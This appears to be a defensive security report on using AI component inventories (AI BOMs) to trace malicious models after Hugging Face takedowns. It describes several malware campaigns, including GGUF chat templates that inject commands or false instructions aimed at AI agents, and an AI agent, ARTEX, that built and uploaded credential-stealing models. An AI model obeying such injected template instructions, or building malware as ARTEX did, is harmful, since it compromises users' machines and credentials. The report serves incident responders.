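# Using AI component inventories for vulnerability tracking and incident response

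## What an AI inventory records and how responders use it

An AI bill of materials (AI BOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in an AI system. Organizations also keep these inventories for licensing and regulatory reasons, but security teams want them for when a publicly available model is reported to be malicious and someone has to find out where the organization runs it. With a good inventory, that person should be able to start with a query instead of searching file servers, reading deployment scripts and asking colleagues.

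The idea of an AI inventory comes from the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the third-party libraries in a conventional program and how they depend on one another. Courtenay Ngo of Microsoft, writing for the industry group SAFECode, traces the demand for SBOMs to supply-chain attacks and to critical flaws such as the one in Log4j, a logging library embedded in many products. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued in 2023 that AI is software, so its models and data belong in an SBOM. The G7 (2026) has since recommended minimum elements for such an SBOM.

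Two formats are in wide use, CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, and Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) defines version 1.7 as an international standard. CycloneDX calls its inventory for machine learning an ML-BOM. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation, and its version 3.0, released in April 2024, added one set of fields for models and another for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SPDX working group considered 103 candidate fields and chose 36. The group made only five compulsory for a model and six for a dataset because it prioritized adoption over completeness, so a record can satisfy the standard and still lack information a responder needs.

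### The parts of an AI system

The central entry is usually the model. A model is stored as a checkpoint, a file or set of files containing the trained weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Most organizations download checkpoints from a hub, a public site for models and datasets such as Hugging Face. Each model on a hub has its own repository, a folder with a history of changes. Each saved state of the repository is called a revision and is identified by a commit hash. A file hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Changing any byte changes the hash, so responders can use it to identify the same file on the hub, on a laptop or in a backup.

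A model's weights run together with other components. A tokenizer turns text into the numbered units the model processes, and turns the model's output back into text. A chat template, a short script shipped with the model, formats the conversation as input. Many services also load an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behavior of a base model. Some publishers pack the weights, tokenizer and chat template into a single file in GGUF, a format for running models locally. The system also includes ordinary software, such as the serving library that loads the checkpoint and answers requests.

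Datasets are the last item on the list. They are seldom stored on the server, but the model weights stored there were trained on them. An inventory can record this link as part of the model's lineage, which is the set of models and datasets used to make it.

OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* covers all of these parts and much else, including benchmark scores, intended users and energy consumption. Little of this additional information helps in an incident. For an organization concerned with vulnerabilities, Ngo highlights the hashes of critical files and the versions of frameworks and libraries.

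### An illustrative record

The record below is a shortened CycloneDX inventory for an invented assistant that helps an insurer's staff answer claims letters. Every name in it is fictional. Real commit and file hashes have 40 or 64 characters, but each is shown here with seven.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 3,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-11-02T09:00:00Z",
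    "lifecycles": [{ "phase": "build" }],
    "component": {
      "type": "application", "bom-ref": "claims-assistant",
      "name": "claims-assistant", "version": "2.4.0" }
  },
  "components": [
    { "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "base-model",
      "name": "example-lab/base-7b", "version": "4b1d9e7",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@4b1d9e7",
      "components": [
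        { "type": "data", "name": "model.safetensors",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c07a51e" }] },
        { "type": "file", "name": "tokenizer.json",
          "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9e3f802" }] }
      ] },
    { "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "claims-adapter",
      "name": "claims-adapter", "version": "12",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "51bd6c4" }],
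      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [
        { "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
          "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@4b1d9e7" } ] },
      "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [{ "ref": "claims-letters" }] } } },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "claims-letters",
      "name": "claims-letters", "version": "2025-06" },
    { "type": "library", "bom-ref": "example-serve",
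      "name": "example-serve", "version": "1.8.2",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/example-serve@1.8.2" }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "claims-assistant",
      "dependsOn": ["base-model", "claims-adapter", "example-serve"] }
  ]
}
```

The base model's entry lists its name and revision, with separate hashes for the weights file and the tokenizer one level down. The revision is a commit hash, which also serves as the version number, following the CycloneDX guide, because models on a hub often have no numbered releases. The insurer made the adapter itself. The adapter's "pedigree" identifies the base model, and its model card identifies the dataset used to train it.

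Small choices in how people fill in these fields determine what a search can find later. The guide allows a short in-line description of a dataset but recommends a separate entry for security purposes, as here, because a separate entry can have its own identifier and history. The guide's own lineage example is less specific, since it names the parent repository of a model derived from one of Meta's Llama models but not the revision. A responder with that record could tell that the parent was a Llama model, but not whether it was the bad revision.

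### The language of a disclosure

An advisory is a published notice that names a vulnerable or malicious component, with instructions for dealing with it. Software maintainers, hubs, security companies and government agencies issue advisories. Some are structured data and others are blog posts.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the international program that assigns unique numbers to publicly known vulnerabilities. People also call the number itself a CVE, so "a CVE in the serving library" means a numbered flaw in that library. Advisories, scanners and inventory tools can use the number to identify the same flaw.

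A Package URL, or purl, is a standard text identifier that contains a component's source, name and version. In the sample record, `pkg:pypi/example-serve@1.8.2` identifies version 1.8.2 of the `example-serve` package from PyPI, the main public index of Python software. For a model on Hugging Face, the commit hash replaces the version number, and a path after a `#` can identify a single file.

A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement is a machine-readable statement of whether a given vulnerability affects a given product, and why. A product can contain a flawed component without being open to attack, for instance when the product never calls the flawed function. In such cases, a supplier's VEX statement can save customers from applying an unnecessary patch.

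### From advisory to fix

An inventory helps a responder only as part of a longer chain of work:

1. An advisory names something, such as a repository, a file hash, a library version or a dataset.
2. The name matches an entry in an inventory.
3. The entry leads to the running deployments that use the component.
4. Someone decides whether the problem affects each deployment.
5. The team fixes the deployment and records the fix.

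If the advisory names revision 4b1d9e7 of the insurer's base model, both the purl and the adapter's pedigree match. If the insurer had copied the repository to an internal server and recorded it under an internal name, the purl would no longer match. Responders could then find a match only by file hash, and only if the advisory included one.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Ecma International's CycloneDX standard lets a record's creator mark its contents as complete, incomplete or unknown, but it includes no mechanism for verifying that the record is accurate or complete. The responder has to know how the organization produces its inventories before treating an empty result as evidence that the component is absent.

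Finding the deployments establishes exposure, meaning that the disclosed component is present in the organization's systems, whether or not harm followed. Responders need other evidence to determine what happened. For a malicious file, they need to know whether any machine opened it, and with what access to passwords and data. For a flaw in a library, they need to know whether an attacker could reach the vulnerable code. Responders can answer these questions using logs and configuration files, and the inventory mostly helps them identify which logs to pull.

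A record of the fix becomes useful when a second vulnerability is disclosed. CycloneDX advises raising a record's version number at every change and using the newest version when several exist. The newest version shows what needs patching today, but an investigator asking what the claims assistant ran in September also needs the older versions, so the organization has to keep them.

### A listed file and a running model

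An inventory entry can show that the claims assistant uses the base model without showing that the model is running. The sample record carries the label "build", which in CycloneDX marks information from the process that assembled the software. Someone may since have deployed the result to forty servers, or to none, or replaced it last week. CycloneDX has a different label, "operations", for an inventory of what is running, and another, "discovery", for a snapshot taken by looking across the network.

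Ordinary software has the same difficulty. According to MITRE's *Leveraging SBOMs Throughout the Enterprise SDLC* (2026), the community around CISA defined six types of SBOM for different stages of a product's life. The earliest describes a planned product whose components may not all exist yet. Models add further difficulties. A server can load an adapter on request and unload it an hour later. A service that fetches its model by branch name at startup gets whatever revision is current that day, which may differ from the one in the inventory. A checkpoint in a developer's download folder, with no service attached, can be missing from every inventory and still be dangerous if opening it runs code.

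Sometimes an organization has no model file because its software calls another company's model over the internet. CycloneDX records such a connection as a service. Responders can use the entry to find which of the organization's applications call the provider, but not which checkpoint the provider is currently running. Ngo warns that even when an organization has a closed model's file, its record may contain only the vendor's name, the model version and a file hash.

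Ngo proposes creating new records as the system changes, including a "Deployed" record when a model goes into production, with the configuration and final model files hashed and signed. This record matches what is running much more closely, but it still describes one moment and has to be linked to particular machines. Security Magazine recommends listing deployment locations in the AI BOM, along with the sensitivity of the data involved. Those entries are harder to keep current because locations change far more often than components do. An organization could instead keep locations in its existing server register and link that to the AI BOM with a shared identifier, which also works if someone maintains it.

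Many organizations do not seem close to either. Harness, which sells software delivery and security tools, surveyed 500 security practitioners in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, and 62% said they had no way to tell where their organization was using large language models, according to VentureBeat's *Seven steps to AI supply chain visibility*. That figure may overstate the problem, because Harness has a commercial interest in the answer and the question covers hosted chatbots as well as downloaded checkpoints. But even if the true figure were half that, many responders who found a match would be unable to tell where the model was being used.

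### What the 2025 use-case document promises

The SBOM for AI Tiger Team, a working group convened by CISA, wrote a document on the uses of AI BOMs that makes the case for using them in incidents. In September 2024 the group planned to build its first set of fields around incident response and compliance, according to the minutes in its *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*. The group finished a final draft, version 0.3, in June 2025. Livesay reported in *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA* (2025) that CISA would publish a version after a review period, but the August minutes give no timeline and mention a wait for new leadership. The SPDX AI Working Group's *Publications* page lists the June draft as the latest version, so the document has the standing of a community draft rather than agency guidance.

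The draft sets out six uses that any AI inventory format should support, including "Vulnerability and Incident Management". The others are regulatory compliance, legal and intellectual property matters, third-party risk, the assessment of open-source models, and the management of models as assets over their lifetime. Rajbahadur and colleagues describe the six as intentionally high-level. Security Magazine gives an example in which a security team responds to a newly announced critical CVE in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The team queries its AI BOMs to identify every affected deployment immediately, which is ambitious, and first patches the systems that face the internet or handle sensitive data.

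Responders can use an inventory to find a model that somebody has already reported, but the inventory does not test the model. SPDX therefore overstates what an inventory can do when it suggests that one would quickly identify problems such as attacks that manipulate a model to deceive an AI system.

Ordinary SBOMs are a rough guide to what an AI inventory can realistically do. OpenSSF's *Improving Risk Management Decisions with SBOM Data* (2025) describes thirteen uses for SBOMs, including showing incident responders which software a problem affects. *What do I do with an SBOM?* (D'Amico, Zalevsky and Mackey, 2025) ranks the same thirteen by maturity. It rates monitoring deployed software for new CVEs as the most mature use and incident response as only moderately mature, even though ordinary software components have had version numbers and vulnerability databases for decades.

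The main published check on the use cases for AI is a mapping exercise. Rajbahadur and colleagues drew 46 requirements from eight studies related to the six uses and found SPDX 3.0 fields that could represent all of them. They presented the result to twelve participants at a Tiger Team meeting and four at an SPDX meeting. The reviewers broadly agreed but noted that a line-by-line check would take longer. The exercise shows that the format can hold the information, but it did not involve a real disclosure or a real set of servers.

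An inventory's fields can be hard to fill. In a trial at a multinational software company, automated collection from sources such as Hugging Face filled 40% of the fields for third-party models. When the researchers asked ten practitioners what they would want to trace, the answers included how a system is configured and where it is deployed. A responder would use that information to get from a matching inventory entry to a server, but the SPDX group judged it too complex to capture in version 3.0 and proposed it for version 3.1.

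## The fake OpenAI repository: tracing copies after a Hugging Face takedown

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as a model for detecting and redacting personal information in text. In early May a lookalike repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. Researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found and reported malware in the repository on May 7, and Hugging Face took it down. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains what the malware did and lists the repository names, file hashes and network addresses connected with it. Other organizations have to search with those lists because the repository is gone.

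The attackers copied OpenAI's model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's own PDF. But their instructions told users to clone the repository (copy the whole folder with the version-control program Git) and then run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. The `loader.py` script produced fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. On Windows, that command led through two more downloads to a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently.

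HiddenLayer then noticed that some accounts that had liked the repository also followed a user called anthfu, who had uploaded six repositories on April 24. All six contained a similar loader that fetched its command from the same address. Their names, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Bonsai-8B-gguf, would look ordinary in a list of models. The instructions in the first version of HiddenLayer's advisory covered only Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The May 8 update extended them to the other six, so a team that had searched on the first afternoon needed to search again and look back at least two weeks instead of one day.

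### Download counts and the number of people exposed

According to HiddenLayer, the repository collected about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and both figures were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts behind the likes, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits. Another 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits, and the remaining ten fit neither pattern.

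The download figure would be hard to interpret even without cheating. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that a model repository can hold many files, so Hugging Face counts requests for only a few chosen ones. A reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?* adds that the default is `config.json`, a short settings file. Every request for it raises the count, even a request for only the file's headers, so a simple script could add thousands of downloads without fetching a model. Cloning the repository, as the fake instructions directed, may not raise the count, so the 244,000 downloads may exclude some of the real victims.

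Hugging Face counts dataset downloads more cautiously, treating all the files that one IP address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*. Public totals for models can also fall later, as users noticed in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, and outsiders cannot tell whether the hub has filtered out fake downloads or corrected some other error. For a responder, the 244,000 figure mostly suggests that the repository was prominent for most of a day, and it doesn't show whether anyone at a particular company downloaded it.

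### What the takedown removed and what it left

The takedown cut off public access to the repository's page, files and commit history. This stopped new downloads, but responders also lost evidence, because nobody outside Hugging Face can now look up which revisions existed or whether `loader.py` changed between them. HiddenLayer's advisory names the repositories but gives no commit hashes.

A smaller case shows why a repository's history matters. In March 2026 somebody uploaded a file that posed as a Qwen2 language model and, when a user loaded it, gave an attacker remote control of the machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) recorded twelve commits in two days, five of them within eleven minutes, before the repository disappeared. The hub counted 108 downloads, and different downloaders may have received different versions. The notice gives the malicious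 file's name and size, 10,240 bytes, but no hash.

Sometimes a third party still has the files. In a separate incident in July 2026, HiddenLayer found that Hugging Face had sent the files from the repositories involved to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where subscribers could still retrieve them. Responders can use such a copy to compute a missing hash or check what a script did.

A takedown does not remove copies people have already made. A copy of Open-OSS/privacy-filter could remain in the folder where a developer cloned it, in Hugging Face's download cache on a laptop or server, or in a container image (a packaged copy of an application and its files). A company's internal mirror of the hub may also keep serving the malicious files to new users. Copies can also spread to other public sites. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes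 an unrelated campaign in which one malicious model was still available from Ollama, another model distributor, after Hugging Face had disabled the originals.

Hugging Face may not notify downloaders when it removes a repository. HiddenLayer wrote that its advisory was for people who might have downloaded the files before the takedown, and the notice about the fake Qwen2 model ends with a similar statement. Neither mentions a message from Hugging Face. Anyone can download an ordinary public model without an account, so Hugging Face would often have no contact details for the people who did.

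Hugging Face's own reports do not show an organization which of its members downloaded Open-OSS/privacy-filter. *Download Analytics* shows an organization's administrators how many bytes each member has downloaded and the date of that member's last download, but not which repositories or files. Hugging Face also sells a more detailed log with one line for each request, but that log is anonymized and goes to the organization that published the model, which in this case was the attacker.

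### Searching inventories and code

Suppose the security team at the insurer in the earlier example has just read the advisory. The team has seven repository names to look for and should start with the AI BOMs. It should search for `pkg:huggingface/Open-OSS/privacy-filter` without a revision, since the advisory does not give one.

The publisher's name in that identifier distinguishes the fake from OpenAI's repository, openai/privacy-filter. An inventory that kept only "privacy-filter" would list the real model and the fake under the same name. Cloned folders are ambiguous in the same way, because Git names them after the repository and leaves out the publisher.

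The team can run the same search over source code, notebooks, deployment scripts and the files that define container images. This would find an application that downloads the model by name. It would probably miss the most likely victim, a developer who saw a trending model, cloned it and ran the loader to try it out. Trying a model this way takes a few minutes and leaves nothing in the company's code. The AI BOMs wouldn't list the model either, unless the developer had already added it to a product, and few could have done that in the 18 hours between the repository's rise and its removal.

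If the AI BOMs contain no match, the insurer can therefore conclude that its products probably do not include the fake model, but it still knows very little about whether its laptops have copies.

### Searching the download cache

Many programs download models through Hugging Face's own software library, which keeps the files in a cache on each machine. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* documents the layout. If somebody at the insurer had fetched the fake model this way, the cache would contain something like this:

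```
~/.cache/huggingface/hub/
└── models--Open-OSS--privacy-filter/
    ├── refs/main                     commit hash last fetched for "main"
    ├── snapshots/<commit hash>/      one folder per downloaded revision
    │   └── loader.py                 link to the stored file
    └── blobs/<file hash>             the file's actual contents
```

This is good evidence because the folder name includes the publisher and each folder under `snapshots` is named after an exact revision, which is more than the advisory provides. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* adds that the library never deletes old files automatically, so earlier revisions stay until a person or a cleanup script removes them. The command `hf cache list`, which appears in OpenSkillIndex's *hf-cli*, prints the cached repositories and can list their revisions. The cache also records when files were last changed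 and last read. A read after the download suggests that a program opened the file, although a backup or a virus scan could also cause one.

Searching the cache's file names for the SHA-256 hashes that HiddenLayer published would normally miss the loader. The cache uses SHA-256 to name the large files that the hub stores separately, but it gives small files tracked directly by Git a SHA-1 name, and a short script like `loader.py` would normally be one of those. To find the loader by hash, the responder has to compute the SHA-256 hash of each file's contents.

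The malware could infect only Windows machines, and on some of these the cache has no hash-based file names to search. The cache relies on symbolic links, small pointers from one file to another, which are not available on every Windows computer. Without them, the library puts ordinary copies in `snapshots` and does not use `blobs`. Users can also move the cache with an environment variable, so searching the default folder may miss it on some servers.

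The command `hf cache verify` does not help after a takedown because it compares cached files with the hub's listing of the repository, which is no longer available. Even before the takedown, a successful check would have confirmed only that the cached files, including the malware, matched the repository.

In this case, the cache probably won't contain a match, because a Git clone bypasses it and goes into whatever folder the user was working in. The clone includes a hidden `.git` folder with the original repository's address and its commit history up to the time of cloning. Searching laptops for that address could find the copy, and its history might be the best surviving record of what the attackers uploaded.

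### Proxy and artifact-store logs

Some companies send all downloads through an artifact store, an internal server that fetches packages and models from public sites and keeps copies. If the insurer does this, the store's logs should show who requested the repository and when, even if that person has since deleted the files. The team should also block the store's copy before anyone else downloads it. Some stores come with scanners that detect known bad models. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes one, Xray, and gives MustEr/gpt2-elite as an example of a model it caught.

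A clone made directly from Hugging Face doesn't pass through the store, so the store's logs are complete only if the company's firewall blocks direct access to Hugging Face. An intruder with enough access to the store could also alter the logs the insurer is relying on. Techzine reports attacks on unpatched versions of Artifactory, JFrog's widely used store, and passes on a security firm's advice to treat such servers as compromised.

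Without a store, the team may still have logs from a web proxy, the server through which office computers reach the internet. Hugging Face encrypts its traffic, so a proxy that does not decrypt it records the hub's domain but not the repository, which is little help in a company where developers use the hub every day. A proxy that does decrypt traffic can record the full address, which identifies the repository, but this helps only if the company has kept its logs back to April 24.

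### Network traces of the malware

HiddenLayer's network indicators are traces of activity after someone ran the loader. They include the address on the text-sharing site, a domain that hosted the later downloads, and the domain that received stolen data. Searching its logs for these is probably the quickest way for the insurer to find actual victims, and it doesn't require a model inventory.

The text-sharing site is a public service with ordinary users, so the team needs the full address of the attackers' page, which only a decrypting proxy would have. Contact with either of the other domains is much more serious. However, the hosting domain served a different malicious program on April 26, which HiddenLayer connects to another campaign, so a machine that contacted this domain may have been infected somewhere else. The team would still have to investigate that machine, but it should not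 assume that the fake model was responsible.

### What a record of the weights misses

The insurer's sample AI BOM contains hashes for the model's weights and tokenizer. The harmful file in Open-OSS/privacy-filter was a Python script in the same folder as the model, so an inventory that hashed only the parts of the model would have left it out.

If an attacker copies the genuine weights into a fake repository, their hash matches that of the real release, and a responder could take the match as proof that the model is authentic. The repository name and revision are safer here because a revision covers every file in the repository, including scripts.

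Hashing every file would help only if a team had the right hashes to compare. The loader in Open-OSS/privacy-filter had a different hash from the loader in the six anthfu repositories, although the two did nearly the same thing. A team that searched only for the first hash would have missed all six repositories. Teams also had no CVE number to search for, because the problem was a malicious upload rather than a flaw in a product.

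The stealer was not in the repository. The Hacker News points out that the attackers could switch it by editing the page on the text-sharing site, without changing the repository or its commit history. HiddenLayer reports that the intermediate batch file varied slightly over time. The stealer's published hash therefore identifies only the copy that HiddenLayer captured, and someone who ran an anthfu loader in April may have received something else. Even a complete inventory of the repository's files could not have shown what ran on that person's computer.

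### From a copy to a compromised machine

Deleting a copy may be enough if the insurer finds it on a Linux server and nobody opened it, but it is not enough if somebody followed the instructions on a Windows laptop.

The laptop itself may hold little evidence. The malware created a scheduled task with a name resembling that of Microsoft Edge's updater, used it once and deleted it within seconds. It also tried to disable the Windows features that security tools use to record suspicious behavior. Centrally stored records of which programs ran are more reliable because the malware could not delete them. If those records are missing, asking the developer may be the best option left.

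HiddenLayer recommends treating any Windows machine that ran the files as fully compromised. It should not be used to log in to anything, and it should be wiped rather than cleaned. Every password, key and access token stored on it needs to be replaced. Browser sessions need to be ended too, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker bypass two-factor login. An AI BOM doesn't list these credentials or sessions, so the insurer would have to work out what the developer could access, which could be a long list for an experienced engineer.

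### Thirteen repositories in one day

A campaign in November 2026 targeted servers instead of personal computers. The security company JFrog discovered it, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes the findings. JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, built and uploaded the malware. It is not known who was directing the agent.

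On November 24 a new account published a fake model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. Its settings file pointed to the attacker's Python code, which ran if the user loaded the model with the `trust_remote_code` option. The code collected passwords and keys from the server's environment. The agent tested it on its own machine first, 14 seconds after the upload, and so published its own API key and database password. Five hours later the account returned under a new name with a second model, mistral-7b-utterance. Hugging Face disabled all thirteen of the campaign's repositories the same day.

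Only two of the thirteen were fake models. Nine were malformed repositories for testing a tokenizer loader, and the other two, judging by their names (lootrepo and loot), were for stolen data. Responders therefore need to check which repository matched, because having a test repository is not the same as having loaded a model that steals passwords.

The change of account name makes inventories harder to search. Hugging Face kept the same internal ID for the account, but a purl contains the visible name. A company would need to search for both names, and it could do so only because JFrog had connected them.

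The second model had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. An inventory tool that looks for weights to hash would have found nothing to record. But this attack targeted the kind of system that AI BOMs describe best, a server that loads models for an application. If the fake model had reached the insurer's servers, the team could have found the affected machines using an inventory with the full repository name and a link to the deployment. The team could also search its code for `trust_remote_code` to find where the attack would have worked.

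Network logs would have been less useful than in May. The malware sent stolen data to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face, so the traffic went to a domain that model servers contact anyway. Satou (2026), in *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend*, had already described a malicious JavaScript package that sent stolen data to private Hugging Face datasets. A responder would have to look for uploads from servers that should only download, and ThreatRoundup suggests blocking such uploads.

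The same choice made it easier to look for victims. JFrog found nothing in the places where stolen data should have arrived, and it knows of no real victim. In the privacy-filter case, the data went to a server the attackers controlled, so outsiders have no comparable way to check.

### nullifAI and the claim about provenance

In the oldest and smallest of the three cases, ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face in January 2025 that the hub's scanner had not flagged. It named the technique nullifAI. The models were in pickle, a Python format for saved objects that can run code when a program opens the file. ReversingLabs reported them on January 20, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. The public report followed in February, and until then anyone who had downloaded one of the models would have had no published name or hash to search for.

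VentureBeat uses this case to argue for AI BOMs, claiming that documented provenance "would have immediately identified which organizations downloaded them." It offers no evidence that any organization has done this, and the details of the case make it unlikely.

An AI BOM belongs to the organization that made it, and no shared register lists every company with a given model. A company with good records could have checked its own systems once ReversingLabs had published the names. Identifying all the organizations involved would have required the hub's download logs, and even those may contain only an IP address for a user who was not logged in.

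These models also probably would not have appeared in many inventories. One repository was called glockr1/ballr7, and the other's name was a long row of zeros. ReversingLabs thought they looked like a proof of concept and noted that they did not imitate any popular model. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because the files used an unusual compression format. A company would have had little reason to put either one into a product. A curious researcher might have downloaded one, but that kind of copy is the least likely to be recorded in an inventory.

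If a researcher did have one, they could not tell from a failed attempt to load it whether the machine was safe. The standard function would have stopped at the compression, but anyone who unpacked the file and opened the pickle inside would have run the malicious code before reaching the damaged part that caused an error.

An ordinary AI BOM suits this case better than the other two in one respect, because the malicious code was in the model file itself and a record of that file's hash would have covered it. But the hashes must be of the same type, and ReversingLabs published SHA-1 hashes while the insurer's sample record uses SHA-256. Neither can be converted into the other, so the insurer would need the original file or a SHA-256 hash from someone who had it. The spreadsheet that VentureBeat recommends as a starting point has columns for a model's source and deployment location but none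 for a revision or a hash, so anyone using it could match only on the repository's name.

A company that sent every download through one artifact store could have searched its logs for two repository names in a few minutes, with or without AI BOMs. It would have needed to keep those logs from before January 20 until the report came out in February.

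## The altered GGUF models: matching names, revisions and file hashes

On November 26, 2026, Malspark, an open-source security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found malicious GGUF files in five of them. Düzgün reported the results the next day in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). The scanner read 572,184 chat templates without running any of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

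The account Mir2k published two of the five models, each with a Windows program hidden at the end of the file. The program steals saved passwords and gives an attacker remote control of the computer. The account timdedid published the other three. Their chat templates add a false instruction to the conversation, aimed at AI agents that can run commands.

By November 27, the Mir2k models had 1,946 downloads and the timdedid models had 482, a total of 2,428. Düzgün treats this as the maximum number of affected users, because one person can download a model more than once. The true number could be higher, since the count leaves out copies on other sites and perhaps Git clones.

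Published accounts of the takedown differ because they describe different days. All five repositories were online when Düzgün published on November 27, and ThreatRoundup repeated that in an article dated December 2. Faisal wrote on November 28 that Hugging Face had disabled all five for breaching its content policy. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's API listed them as disabled on November 29. The takedown therefore happened on November 27 or 28. The download count had reached 2,807 by then, 379 more than Malspark had counted.

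### Two models that changed after upload

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of metadata, which includes the tokenizer and the chat template. It then lists the tensors (the arrays of numbers that make up the weights), followed by the weights themselves. Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the header points to. Mir2k put the Windows program after the last tensor, outside those parts, so the models loaded and answered normally.

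Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with clean chat templates. On November 26 the account replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. With the new templates, the model began every reply with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user copied and ran that line, it would unpack the program hidden in the model file and start it, but loading the model alone would not infect a computer.

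The files a user received therefore depend on the revision. Someone who downloaded a model on November 25 has the hidden program but not the template that triggers it. The first of the two new templates looked for the model file at a fixed location in the Downloads folder, so the command would probably have failed for anyone who kept the file elsewhere. The second searched the user's whole profile for it.

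A responder can tell these cases apart if the AI BOM records the commit hash, but not if it records only `Mir2k/Huihui-Qwen3.5-9B-abliterated-GGUF`. Without the hash, the next best evidence is the download time, from a proxy log or the cache. Hugging Face's download totals don't help because they combine all revisions.

The distinction matters mostly for deciding which computers to examine first. Every copy contains the hidden program and needs to come out of use, but only users with a changed template would have seen the command. KIberblick advises companies not to delete a file until someone has decided whether it is needed as evidence. A copy from November 24 or 25 could also be worth keeping because the public can no longer retrieve the older revisions from the hub.

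A search for the two model names would also have missed most of the 14 repositories that the Mir2k account created on November 22. Twelve were empty placeholders named after models that people expected to be released, such as Qwen4-27B. Searching inventories for the account name would cover all 14, including any that Mir2k might have filled later.

### One file under four names

The three timdedid repositories had different names but contained the same file, byte for byte. One was called `qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored`, although the model inside was a Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters. A fourth copy was on Ollama as `timdedid/qwen3-1.7b-cyber`. KIberblick requested that model's manifest, the list of files that Ollama would deliver, and found that the SHA-256 hash of the model file matched a malicious file in Malspark's analysis. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads on November 29, after Hugging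 Face had disabled the other three.

A responder searching for this model by name needs four names from two sites, and would still miss a copy that a colleague had saved as `test.gguf`. Searching for a single file hash finds all of these copies. Hugging Face's cache normally also uses that hash as the filename for a file this large.

Responders need to check what a published hash refers to. ThreatRoundup gives a SHA-256 hash for Mir2k's unpacked Windows program. It would not match the hash of any model file, because the program is only a small part of each one. Finding a file with that hash elsewhere on a computer would be far more serious, since it would mean that someone had probably run the command.

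### Three fingerprints for one model

Suppose the insurer's security team has obtained one of the Mir2k files as it stood on November 27. The team computes three hashes from it. One covers the whole file. Another covers only the weights, from the start of the first tensor to the end of the last, and so leaves out the hidden program. The third covers only the text of the chat template. The team then computes the same hashes for five files on its own machines, with these invented results:

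| File on the insurer's machines | Whole file | Weights only | Template only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded November 25 | 3fa91c0 | b27e5d4 | 60c8e1a |
| Downloaded November 27 | 8d02f7b | b27e5d4 | f419a36 |
| November 27 download, renamed | 8d02f7b | b27e5d4 | f419a36 |
| November 27 download, cleaned, with the old template restored | 17ce6a9 | b27e5d4 | 60c8e1a |
| November 27 download, re-quantized | c5580de | 92af013 | f419a36 |

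The team can find the November 27 download and its renamed copy by searching for the whole-file hash, 8d02f7b. A match leaves almost no doubt about what the file is. But the team would miss the November 25 download, which contains the same hidden program, unless it also had the hash of that earlier revision.

The weights-only hash, b27e5d4, matches the first four files. It is useful for finding every version of a model whose publisher kept changing the parts around the weights. But it also produces false alarms, and one of the four matches here is the cleaned copy, which is harmless. If Mir2k had taken the weights unchanged from another publisher's GGUF file, that publisher's harmless original would match too.

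The template-only hash, f419a36, matches both November 27 files and the re-quantized one. The team would use it to look for the malicious instruction, and it would also match a completely different model with the same template. It does not match the November 25 download, whose template was clean.

Matching these hashes won't detect a hidden program in a file that nobody has reported. To find one, the team has to check whether the file continues past the end of its last tensor. Malspark's free tool, gguf-radar, does this and also examines the template, without running the model. KIberblick had not tested gguf-radar and recommends reading its code before use, since its repository dates only from November 27. Ordinary antivirus software is a poor substitute because it raised no alert on the live files.

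The two narrower hashes are also harder to share. Standard tools can compute a SHA-256 hash of a whole file, but two teams will get the same template hash only if they extract the text in the same way, down to the last line break. For the weights hash, they would have to agree on the order of the tensors and how to treat the padding between them. An organization that wants to use these hashes will mostly have to compute them itself, preferably when it first downloads a model, and record the method.

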